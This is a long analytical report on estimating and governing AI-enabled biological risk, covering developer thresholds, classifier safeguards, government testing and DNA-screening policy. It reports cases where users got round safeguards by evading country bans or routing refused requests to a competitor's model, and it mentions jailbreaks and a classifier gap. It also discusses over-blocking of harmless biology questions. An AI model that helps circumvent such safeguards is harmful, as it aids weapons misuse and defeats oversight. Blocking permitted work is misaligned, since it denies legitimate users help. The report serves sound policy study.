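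Righetti tested the two factors separately and together. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Righetti estimated willingness by comparison with other rare events. A colleague's review of past cases found about two people with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, or 0.01 per million people a year. Publicly listed attempts to assassinate an American president suggest a rate of about 0.1 per million. For graduates, he chose a value between the two, 0.03. Forecasters' answers for graduates ranged from below 0.01 to 100 per million, and he gave them less weight because he suspected some had misread the question.

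Public records may miss most attempts. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate.

If people without the necessary skills are as willing to try as those who have them, the model's baseline values imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of which would fail. People with neither a doctorate nor a science degree would make two of those attempts. The public record shows far fewer, so either most attempts go unnoticed or the assumed willingness is too high. If it is too high, that would matter especially in the scenario, where people without doctorates cause almost four-fifths of the releases.

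Benchmarks, trials and forecasts do little to settle this. The model has no input for benchmark scores, so a higher score changes the estimate only if someone judges that it means people will succeed more often in the laboratory. Trials can measure laboratory success on harmless substitutes, and written planning studies can test part of operational success. Neither shows how many people would attack, and researchers can't safely test whether a released virus would cause an epidemic. Forecasters can estimate the number of attackers and the chance of an epidemic, but these estimates are based on their beliefs rather than on direct measurements.

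Righetti expects willingness to be harder to estimate than the other quantities. Government agencies have a better chance of estimating it than outside researchers, because they may know about unpublicized plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned.

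## How AI developers turn results into safeguards

Before each release, an AI developer has to decide how much protection a model needs, and it can't wait for someone to measure how many people would attempt an attack. The largest developers have therefore published frameworks that each set one or more capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer commits in advance to requiring stronger safeguards.

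### How the decision rule works

AI developers' basic commitment is not to release a model with a specified dangerous ability unless specified protections are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked this way in 2025, linking each capability threshold to a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 added defences against persistent misuse and against theft by sophisticated non-state groups.

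Developers define thresholds in words, such as whether a model can "significantly" help a person with basic scientific training. Most of their tests produce numbers, so someone has to judge what score would show that a model has reached the threshold. Because no single test measures whether a model can give that much help, developers combine benchmark scores, planning trials and the impressions of red-teamers, specialists who probe a model for dangerous behaviour.

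The rule also has to cover unclear results. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply the higher level if a model reached a threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. If the evidence left a 30 per cent chance that a model was over the threshold, for example, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its safeguards, while a developer that waited for proof would not.

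Company leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic in 2025, these were the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the leadership. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, can request an outside review of its risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

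The people who apply the rule therefore work for the company that profits from the release, and that company can rewrite the rule. Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. But he wants them to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count, because a commitment means little if a company keeps it only when it agrees with the result.

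### The thresholds of three developers

The table compares the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. "CB" stands for chemical and biological, and "CBRN" also includes radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | CBRN uplift 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
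| Higher threshold | CB-2: can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop novel weapons | Critical: helps experts to create new and highly dangerous threats, or does the work without people | None |
| Position on its models | Treats several as past CB-1, but judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 | Treats GPT-6 Astra as High as a precaution, but not as Critical | Reported an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 |

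*CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's material, gives the wording of CB-1. This threshold resembles the one Anthropic used in 2025, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI now set almost the same two thresholds, a lower one for people with little training who want a known weapon and a higher one for experts who want a new one. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the attacker's resources and the added harm, so a highly trained attacker with little money fits it better than the lower thresholds of the other two.

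The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses those available in 2023. Fixing the year prevents a series of small improvements from hiding a large total change. If each of five successive models made people 20 per cent more successful than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the fifth would make people about two and a half times as successful as they were with the baseline tools.

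### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic began preparing stronger protections before it had a model that clearly needed them. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below the biological threshold to be released under ASL-2. But the model had improved on some tasks related to weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards to be ready in time, and it expected to need practice in running them.

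That next model was Claude Opus 4. A summary of its *System card* lists ten kinds of biological test, including a planning trial, red-teaming by experts, written virology tasks and an attempt to get past the screening of DNA orders. Several results worried Anthropic. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that people who used Opus 4 in the planning trial did 2.53 times as well as the control group. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude had gone from below the expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably above it within a year. Some outside red-teamers said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested.

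Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less. Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold and did not apply the new protections to it. Using the same kinds of test, the company was willing to rule out the danger for Sonnet 4 but not for the other model.

Anthropic also had one contrary result. In a small laboratory pilot it ran in 2024, some of the eight participants could use Claude and the others had only the internet, and Anthropic found no sign of uplift. However, both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people believed. The pilot was too small, and its tasks too basic, to settle either question. The much larger Active Site trial had not yet started when Anthropic made its decision, so it had almost no laboratory evidence to weigh against the written tests.

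#### Where the cut-offs came from

The cut-off on the virology test is easy to understand because it comes from the scores of human experts, but the cut-off for the planning trial is harder to justify. Anthropic based it on its own threat modelling and set it at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 per cent, so a plan would have to score an impossible 125 per cent to reach the cut-off. A ratio of 2.53 corresponds to a score of about 63 per cent, which is high in absolute terms but only about half of what the cut-off requires.

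Anthropic consulted Deloitte, SecureBio and other specialists on its threat models, but it withheld most of the details to avoid encouraging misuse. Outsiders therefore cannot check how it derived the fivefold cutoff from those models. Anthropic based its decision on the results as a whole rather than on crossing that cutoff. It concluded that it could no longer show that the model was safely below the threshold.

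Anthropic also ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it might remove the new protections if further testing showed that they were unnecessary for Opus 4.

#### What the decision changed

The specialists had told Anthropic that an attacker would mostly need help over a long period, with repeated questions. Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards at long chains of assistance rather than trying to block every fact that anyone can look up. It was especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past all of a system's protections.

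The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and stop the exchange if it involves a prohibited use. Anthropic wrote rules that divide requests into prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to its threat models. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Slower systems check past exchanges for anything the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and can exempt vetted organisations from some blocks.

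These measures would be useless if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and ran the model without the safeguards. Anthropic says it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to copy, which gives the company time to notice.

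### OpenAI's "High" designation

OpenAI reached a similar position within months. By April 2025 it had reversed its earlier assessment and concluded that its models were approaching its "High" threshold, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In July it applied the designation to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. This was the first OpenAI product to get the biological safeguards for that level, which included extra training to refuse dual-use requests, always-on classifiers, and procedures for acting against users who broke the rules.

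OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. Like Anthropic, it applied strong safeguards because it could not rule the danger out. Under its framework, a model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level must also have them during development, because theft or misuse inside the company could be disastrous even before release.

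Google DeepMind issued an early warning for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a few weeks later. Its framework is designed to trigger alerts before a model reaches the threshold, so an alert is weaker evidence of danger than a "High" designation. But by the end of that summer, none of the three companies could confidently rule out that its most capable model could help someone cause biological harm.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

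In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, the company now puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. It also publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. The report of 14 August describes the situation up to 15 July.

Anthropic had already judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, because the model gave specific advice that saved even experts a lot of time. The remaining question for known weapons is therefore mainly how well the safeguards work. For novel weapons, the question is still whether a model can help at all.

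Anthropic also reworded the novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for the scarce human expertise that making such weapons requires. Mowshowitz thinks this describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same harm. On a strict reading, a model that made an existing team of specialists five times faster, without replacing any of them, might stay below the threshold.

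Anthropic based its judgement on uplift trials, comparisons with experts, the opinions of specialists who had worked with the models, and how much the models helped with realistic biological tasks. The results showed that Mythos 5 helped a lot. But Anthropic found that the model had poor strategic judgement and concluded that it could not yet replace the missing experts. A Benzinga article carried by Webull reports that the company rated the risk as low for both known and novel weapons, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones.

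Mowshowitz doubts that a model's poor strategic judgement is as reassuring as Anthropic believes. A team that already has a good strategy may be stuck on one technical problem, and a single useful answer could then be enough. This objection is strongest for well-resourced teams, which CB-2 is meant to cover.

#### The estimate behind "low"

The report also contains a rough calculation of the likelihood of a catastrophe with a novel weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20 per cent per decade.

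Multiplying the lowest values gives a chance of one in 200,000 per decade for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives one in 500. If there are about ten such actors, these values give the overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes, which run from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range.

Even a small probability matters because Anthropic expects such an event to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic estimates that a 1 per cent annual chance of another COVID-sized disaster could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. One chance in 50 per decade is about 0.2 per cent a year, so the expected loss from an event ten times as damaging would be twice that. A "low" rating can still be reasonable if Anthropic's models, with their safeguards on, account for only a small part of this risk.

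Mowshowitz considers the probabilities too low. He thinks history suggests that large states would often make an attempt if they thought it could work, and that accidental release is more likely than Anthropic assumes. The steps also depend on one another, because more actors may try if a model makes success more likely. A fixed figure for attempts can therefore understate how much a better model would raise the risk.

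#### Doubts about the verdict

Anthropic protects its newest models against novel-weapons misuse even though it says they have not crossed the CB-2 threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* attributes this mismatch in Mythos 5's case to the way thresholds work. When a company needs positive evidence to declare a threshold crossed, weak tests tend to produce the verdict "not crossed". The article favours intermediate warning levels, which would let uncertain results openly trigger some protection. Anthropic treated Opus 4 similarly in 2025, when doubt was enough to trigger the higher level of protection.

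An outside assessment of the next version shows how a weak test could have this effect. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably remains below CB-2, but questions an automated test in which people and models design genetic sequences. The human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model had a two-hour limit on tool use and could process a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Since models usually do better on hard tasks when they can work for longer, the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do.

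A low rating also depends on the safeguards running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the Risk Report. From May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards began, to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not cover some traffic from contractors who gave feedback on the models, because the system had labelled it as internal use. About 50,000 people were involved. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Contractors are a less worrying group than the general public, but the fault lasted almost a year.

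### The cost of each kind of error

Safeguards that are too weak may let a model help someone cause a catastrophe, while overly strict ones keep people from using a tool that could help them treat patients or develop medicines. This loss of access was unusually visible in Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model in the summer of 2026.

Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so the company launched it with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to the less capable Opus 5 instead. Anthropic expected this to frustrate many legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while the company developed more precise classifiers.

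Users of Claude Fable 5 reported that its biology safeguards blocked harmless requests and that some sessions stopped mid-task, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology questions passed to Opus 5 by about 85 per cent. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and clinicians get more help. The system still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, as Anthropic acknowledges.

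The 85 per cent figure is the drop in how often the system diverts questions, so it mainly measures how much the change helps legitimate users. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no comparable figure for dangerous requests that now get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the company made the classifier more accurate or partly just more lenient.

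False alarms are very hard to avoid when malicious users are rare. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 innocent questions for every malicious one. Developers can block a narrower range of topics, but they can't expect most of the people they block to be dangerous.

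A rough calculation shows why a developer might accept this. Righetti's scenario for a highly capable AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its model is that capable, and expects its safeguards to prevent half of the harm, the safeguards would save about 600 lives a year on average. If willingness to attack is a tenth of what Righetti assumes, the figure falls to about 60. The safeguards would do more harm than good if they slowed medical research enough to cause more deaths than they prevented. No developer has published an estimate of how many deaths such delays would cause.

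### Acting before the evidence is clear

Righetti argues in an essay for METR that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. He separates when to start work on safeguards from when they must be reliable. Classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company starts only after a trial finds a large effect, it will have to delay its next model or release it without properly tested safeguards.

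He adds that using safeguards early makes them better and cheaper. Customers complain about false alarms, testers find weaknesses, and the developer can correct both while the danger is still modest. Anthropic gave much the same reason for protecting Opus 4 early. Fable 5 fits this argument less well. Anthropic had run biology classifiers for about a year before launching it, but still used a very broad block because it had not finished a precise one for the wider range of dual-use research.

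This is a reason to have safeguards ready, but it leaves open how much to block in the meantime. A company could finish its classifiers, test them on a small part of its traffic and leave them off for most users until the evidence of risk was stronger. The classifiers would then block fewer legitimate requests, but an attacker might misuse the model before that evidence arrived.

The case against acting on weak evidence is that early signs of danger may be misleading. When Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards in 2025, they relied heavily on written tests and planning exercises. The Active Site trial then found no significant effect from using models of the same generation on novices' success in the laboratory, and some forecasters lowered their risk estimates. If a company had waited for the trial, it would have had less reason to impose strict limits on those models.

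Precautions can also be hard to remove. Anthropic said it might withdraw the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but it would first have had to rule out the dangerous ability, which its tests could no longer do. Meanwhile, more capable models appeared, and Anthropic thought they needed the protections more. If every uncertain result adds a restriction and only a clear negative result removes one, restrictions will tend to accumulate regardless of the true risk.

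Others think false reassurance is the greater danger. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge as a barrier and use inadequate benchmarks. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but chemistry is an imperfect guide to biology. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, made a chemical weapon, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

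The precautionary decisions of 2025 look reasonable mainly because they blocked only a limited class of requests and the companies could reverse them. The broad block on Fable 5 needed stronger evidence because it affected far more legitimate users. By then, Anthropic had stronger evidence from specialists and biologists who had worked with its 2026 models, though much of it came from small exercises without a control group.

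### Evidence from observed misuse

Developers can also learn from how people try to use their models. In all five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse, the scientists had got around the company's ban on use from certain countries. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists, including people linked to military institutions, covert access to Claude. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused such requests, the platform passed them to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

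In another case, a researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan work on how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly helped with data analysis and study planning. Anthropic estimates that these models helped much less than its better ones would have.

The classifiers did not stop the other three projects. In one, a customer of a reselling service had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The research's stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen its ability to evade the immune system. The last two projects concerned venoms and toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. A researcher on one of these two told Claude to keep the identity of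 certain agents vague in progress reports.

Anthropic says the classifiers allowed the toxin work by design, because it built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The people in these cases were trained scientists, often with state support, who were studying new or modified agents. They fall under the CB-2 threat model, which the main safeguard was not designed for, as it was built for CB-1.

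Evaluations show what a model can do, but Anthropic points out that they can't demonstrate that anyone would use the ability to develop a weapon. Trials leave the same question open. The cases help with it by showing that scientists doing sensitive work want these models enough to hide who they are. They also show how users respond to a block, for example by moving to a weaker model or another company's. The benefit of one developer's safeguards therefore depends partly on which requests its competitors' models will answer.

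The cases can't show that an attack is near, and Anthropic says it isn't presenting them as evidence of one. They also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how the same researchers would have done without Claude. Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, so they are weak evidence of how common such work is. Anthropic separately checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

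Outsiders can't verify the accounts, because Anthropic withheld the names, countries and most technical details, partly to protect the scientists. The company also draws conclusions that suit its business, such as the need to retain data on what customers do. But the cases support its general point that a classifier cannot reliably infer a scientist's purpose from a technical question.

Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced an access programme for biology, set up in partnership with the US government. If users were checked, fewer legitimate scientists would be blocked, but checks offer less protection against insiders. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom investigators held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed.

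## How governments use the results

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety policy, so governments that want firmer assurance have to test models themselves or impose legal duties on developers. Britain and the United States have mostly relied on testing, while the European Union, California and New York have passed laws. The US government has also tightened control over synthetic DNA, one of the materials an attacker might need, which it can do regardless of test results.

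### Tests by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests leading models, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. Models first matched the institute's expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024, and by late 2025 they exceeded it by up to 60 per cent. They were up to 90 per cent better than experts at working out why a laboratory experiment had failed.

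How impressive these figures are depends on the baseline. The AI Security Institute gives an expert score of 38 per cent on its biology questions, so a model 60 per cent better would score about 61 per cent. But in the same report it gives an average of 40 to 50 per cent for biologists with doctorates, and 61 is only 22 per cent better than 50. The people who set the baselines had doctorates or equivalent experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy and little knowledge of laboratory work. The models would be ahead in any case, but perhaps by much less than 60 per cent.

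The institute also measures uplift. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory. The Active Site trial found no significant effect, but the two results are compatible because that trial tested whether novices could do the laboratory work themselves rather than write a procedure.

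The institute also reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an LLM. That alone doesn't establish uplift, which also depends on how many would have succeeded without one. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without an LLM learned to keep human cells alive.

Such distinctions can be lost by the time the evidence reaches policymakers. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), which carries the advice of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, cites controlled trials as showing that people with modest scientific backgrounds do significantly stronger work with AI. This fairly describes several written trials, but not the largest laboratory trial.

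The institute often tests models before launch, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* notes. It tests by agreement with the developers and has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so its influence depends on companies wanting its opinion and ministers acting on its findings.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It too works with developers by agreement and cannot block a release. Its first benchmark with an outside partner, Scale AI, covers chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions with ambiguous uses, which Scale has tested on about 30 models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored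 about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

Scale presents the test as a way to study how much a novice could gain. However, the published scores describe only the models, and measuring uplift would require a trial with people. One advantage over public benchmarks is that Scale kept the questions private.

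In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advised the American centre to be selective, since AI companies already run many costly biological tests. It suggested that the centre first identify the worst outcomes, then work out which abilities would contribute to them, and build tests only for those abilities. This would keep the centre, a small public body, from spending its money on lesser dangers.

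#### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for monitoring biological threats and developing countermeasures against priority pathogens.

The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* sets out the government's plan for the lab, an independent non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Despite the lab's name, its first task is not to test AI models. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology,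 will also collaborate. The plan gives the lab no power over developers, but its work could still reduce the harm from an attack and would be just as useful in a natural epidemic.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that lets a regulator demand access to a model. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ultimately order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

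The Act itself says little about how to test for biological risk. The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is one of four that signatories must always assess. The code lists methods including question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and also accepts expert panels and forecasts of general trends as background evidence. Signatories must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it.

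California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a new model. One such risk is a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law excludes information publicly available in much the same form from non-AI sources. Assessing this risk therefore involves roughly the same comparison as an uplift study with an internet-only control group.

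New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was later amended to follow California's law closely and is not yet in force.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Publish a risk framework and follow it | Largely as in California |
| Who sees the results | The AI Office gets the full report, and the public a summary where necessary | The public gets a summary at release | Largely as in California |
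| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws sets a maximum test score, uplift or probability of an attack. Developers choose their own thresholds, and the regulator mainly checks whether the thresholds are adequate, in the EU, or whether the company has kept to them, in California. This lets companies adjust their tests as older ones saturate, which a fixed score in a statute would make difficult. It also means two companies could get the same result, reach opposite decisions and both comply with California's law.

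### The new American rules on synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and an attacker who wanted to build a virus might try to do the same. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Jason Gammack, explains that a supplier screens an order by comparing its sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If the supplier finds a match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says screening costs money and delays some orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the customer.

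On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new policy, known as NSTM-6. It replaces a framework from 2024 that, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, already made the use of screened suppliers a condition of federal research funding. What is new is that the government will verify the screening and punish violations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work:

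- Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with screening software that NIST has tested. They must keep records for at least eight years.
- Screening services report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
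- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not take full effect until October 2027. It applies only through federal funding, so it does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who receive none. A lone attacker would probably be in that group. Suppliers with both federally funded and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to.

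Specialists have pointed out other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of coverage in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the policy but worries that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

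Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders. Two bipartisan bills would go in that direction, and California is considering one of its own. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have a commercial reason to prefer controls on DNA to controls on their models, but many other signatories, including Nobel laureates and former security officials, have no such reason.

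Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if suppliers have to screen to sell in the United States, foreign companies will adopt the same practice without a treaty. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

### Acting without an agreed estimate of uplift

President Trump ordered the new DNA policy in May 2025, before the Active Site trial had begun. The case for the policy does not depend on the trial's result, because screening applies to attackers whether or not a model helped them.

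In Righetti's risk model, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16 per cent without further help from AI and 1.14 per cent if AI helps a great deal. If screening stopped a third of the releases, a figure chosen only for illustration, these chances would fall to about 0.11 and 0.76 per cent. Screening therefore has some value either way, but it is worth more money and inconvenience if AI models give more uplift. A filter on an AI model that gives no uplift, by contrast, would not lower the risk at all.

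Checks on materials also don't depend on which model someone uses, which matters most for open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, whose team tested several of these models, calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost".

#### RAND's nine layers

In August 2026 Guerra and colleagues at RAND published a strategy for preventing AI-enabled attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. It starts from the assumption that someone will eventually get past any single safeguard. RAND (2026) groups its nine measures as follows:

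| Aim | Measures |
|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open-weight models and access programmes for vetted users |
| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | Two: monitoring the use of AI models, and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning of outbreaks, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response |

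The deterrence measures are aimed mainly at states, which may decide not to attack if they expect to be identified or expect a quick response to limit the damage.

Detection matters because a project's separate steps may look harmless. Someone might question several AI models and buy from several suppliers without any one company seeing enough to be suspicious. According to Homeland Security Newswire, RAND wants these companies to pool what they see, which would need a central system that no company could build alone. Pooling would also help with Esvelt's concern about split orders, but companies would have to share data about their customers, nearly all of whom would be innocent.

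Early warning and rapid response would also save lives in a natural epidemic, so governments have good reason to pay for them even if AI uplift turns out to be small. Restrictions on biological data are harder to justify without evidence that AI makes the data dangerous, because open data also speeds up medical research. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra acknowledges that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. Guerra proposes giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive data, and cites existing controls on access to human genome data as a precedent.

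RAND's main argument for starting now is that some of the measures will take years to build. The DNA policy supports this, since nearly two and a half years will pass between Trump's order and its full effect. By comparison, OpenAI went from o3 to GPT-6 Astra in about 17 months.

#### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment of the evidence. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Bengio and colleagues consider it well established that leading models can give detailed, expert-level laboratory advice. They are much less certain about the effect on real attacks, and find it hard to judge how much the need for materials and practical skill still hinders attackers.

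The report presents strong test results alongside the practical barriers, without combining them into a single estimate of risk. It describes layers of safeguards as a way to manage risks that any single safeguard misses, and makes no policy recommendations. It came out in February 2026, the same month as the Active Site results, so it could not weigh the most important laboratory evidence against the high test scores.

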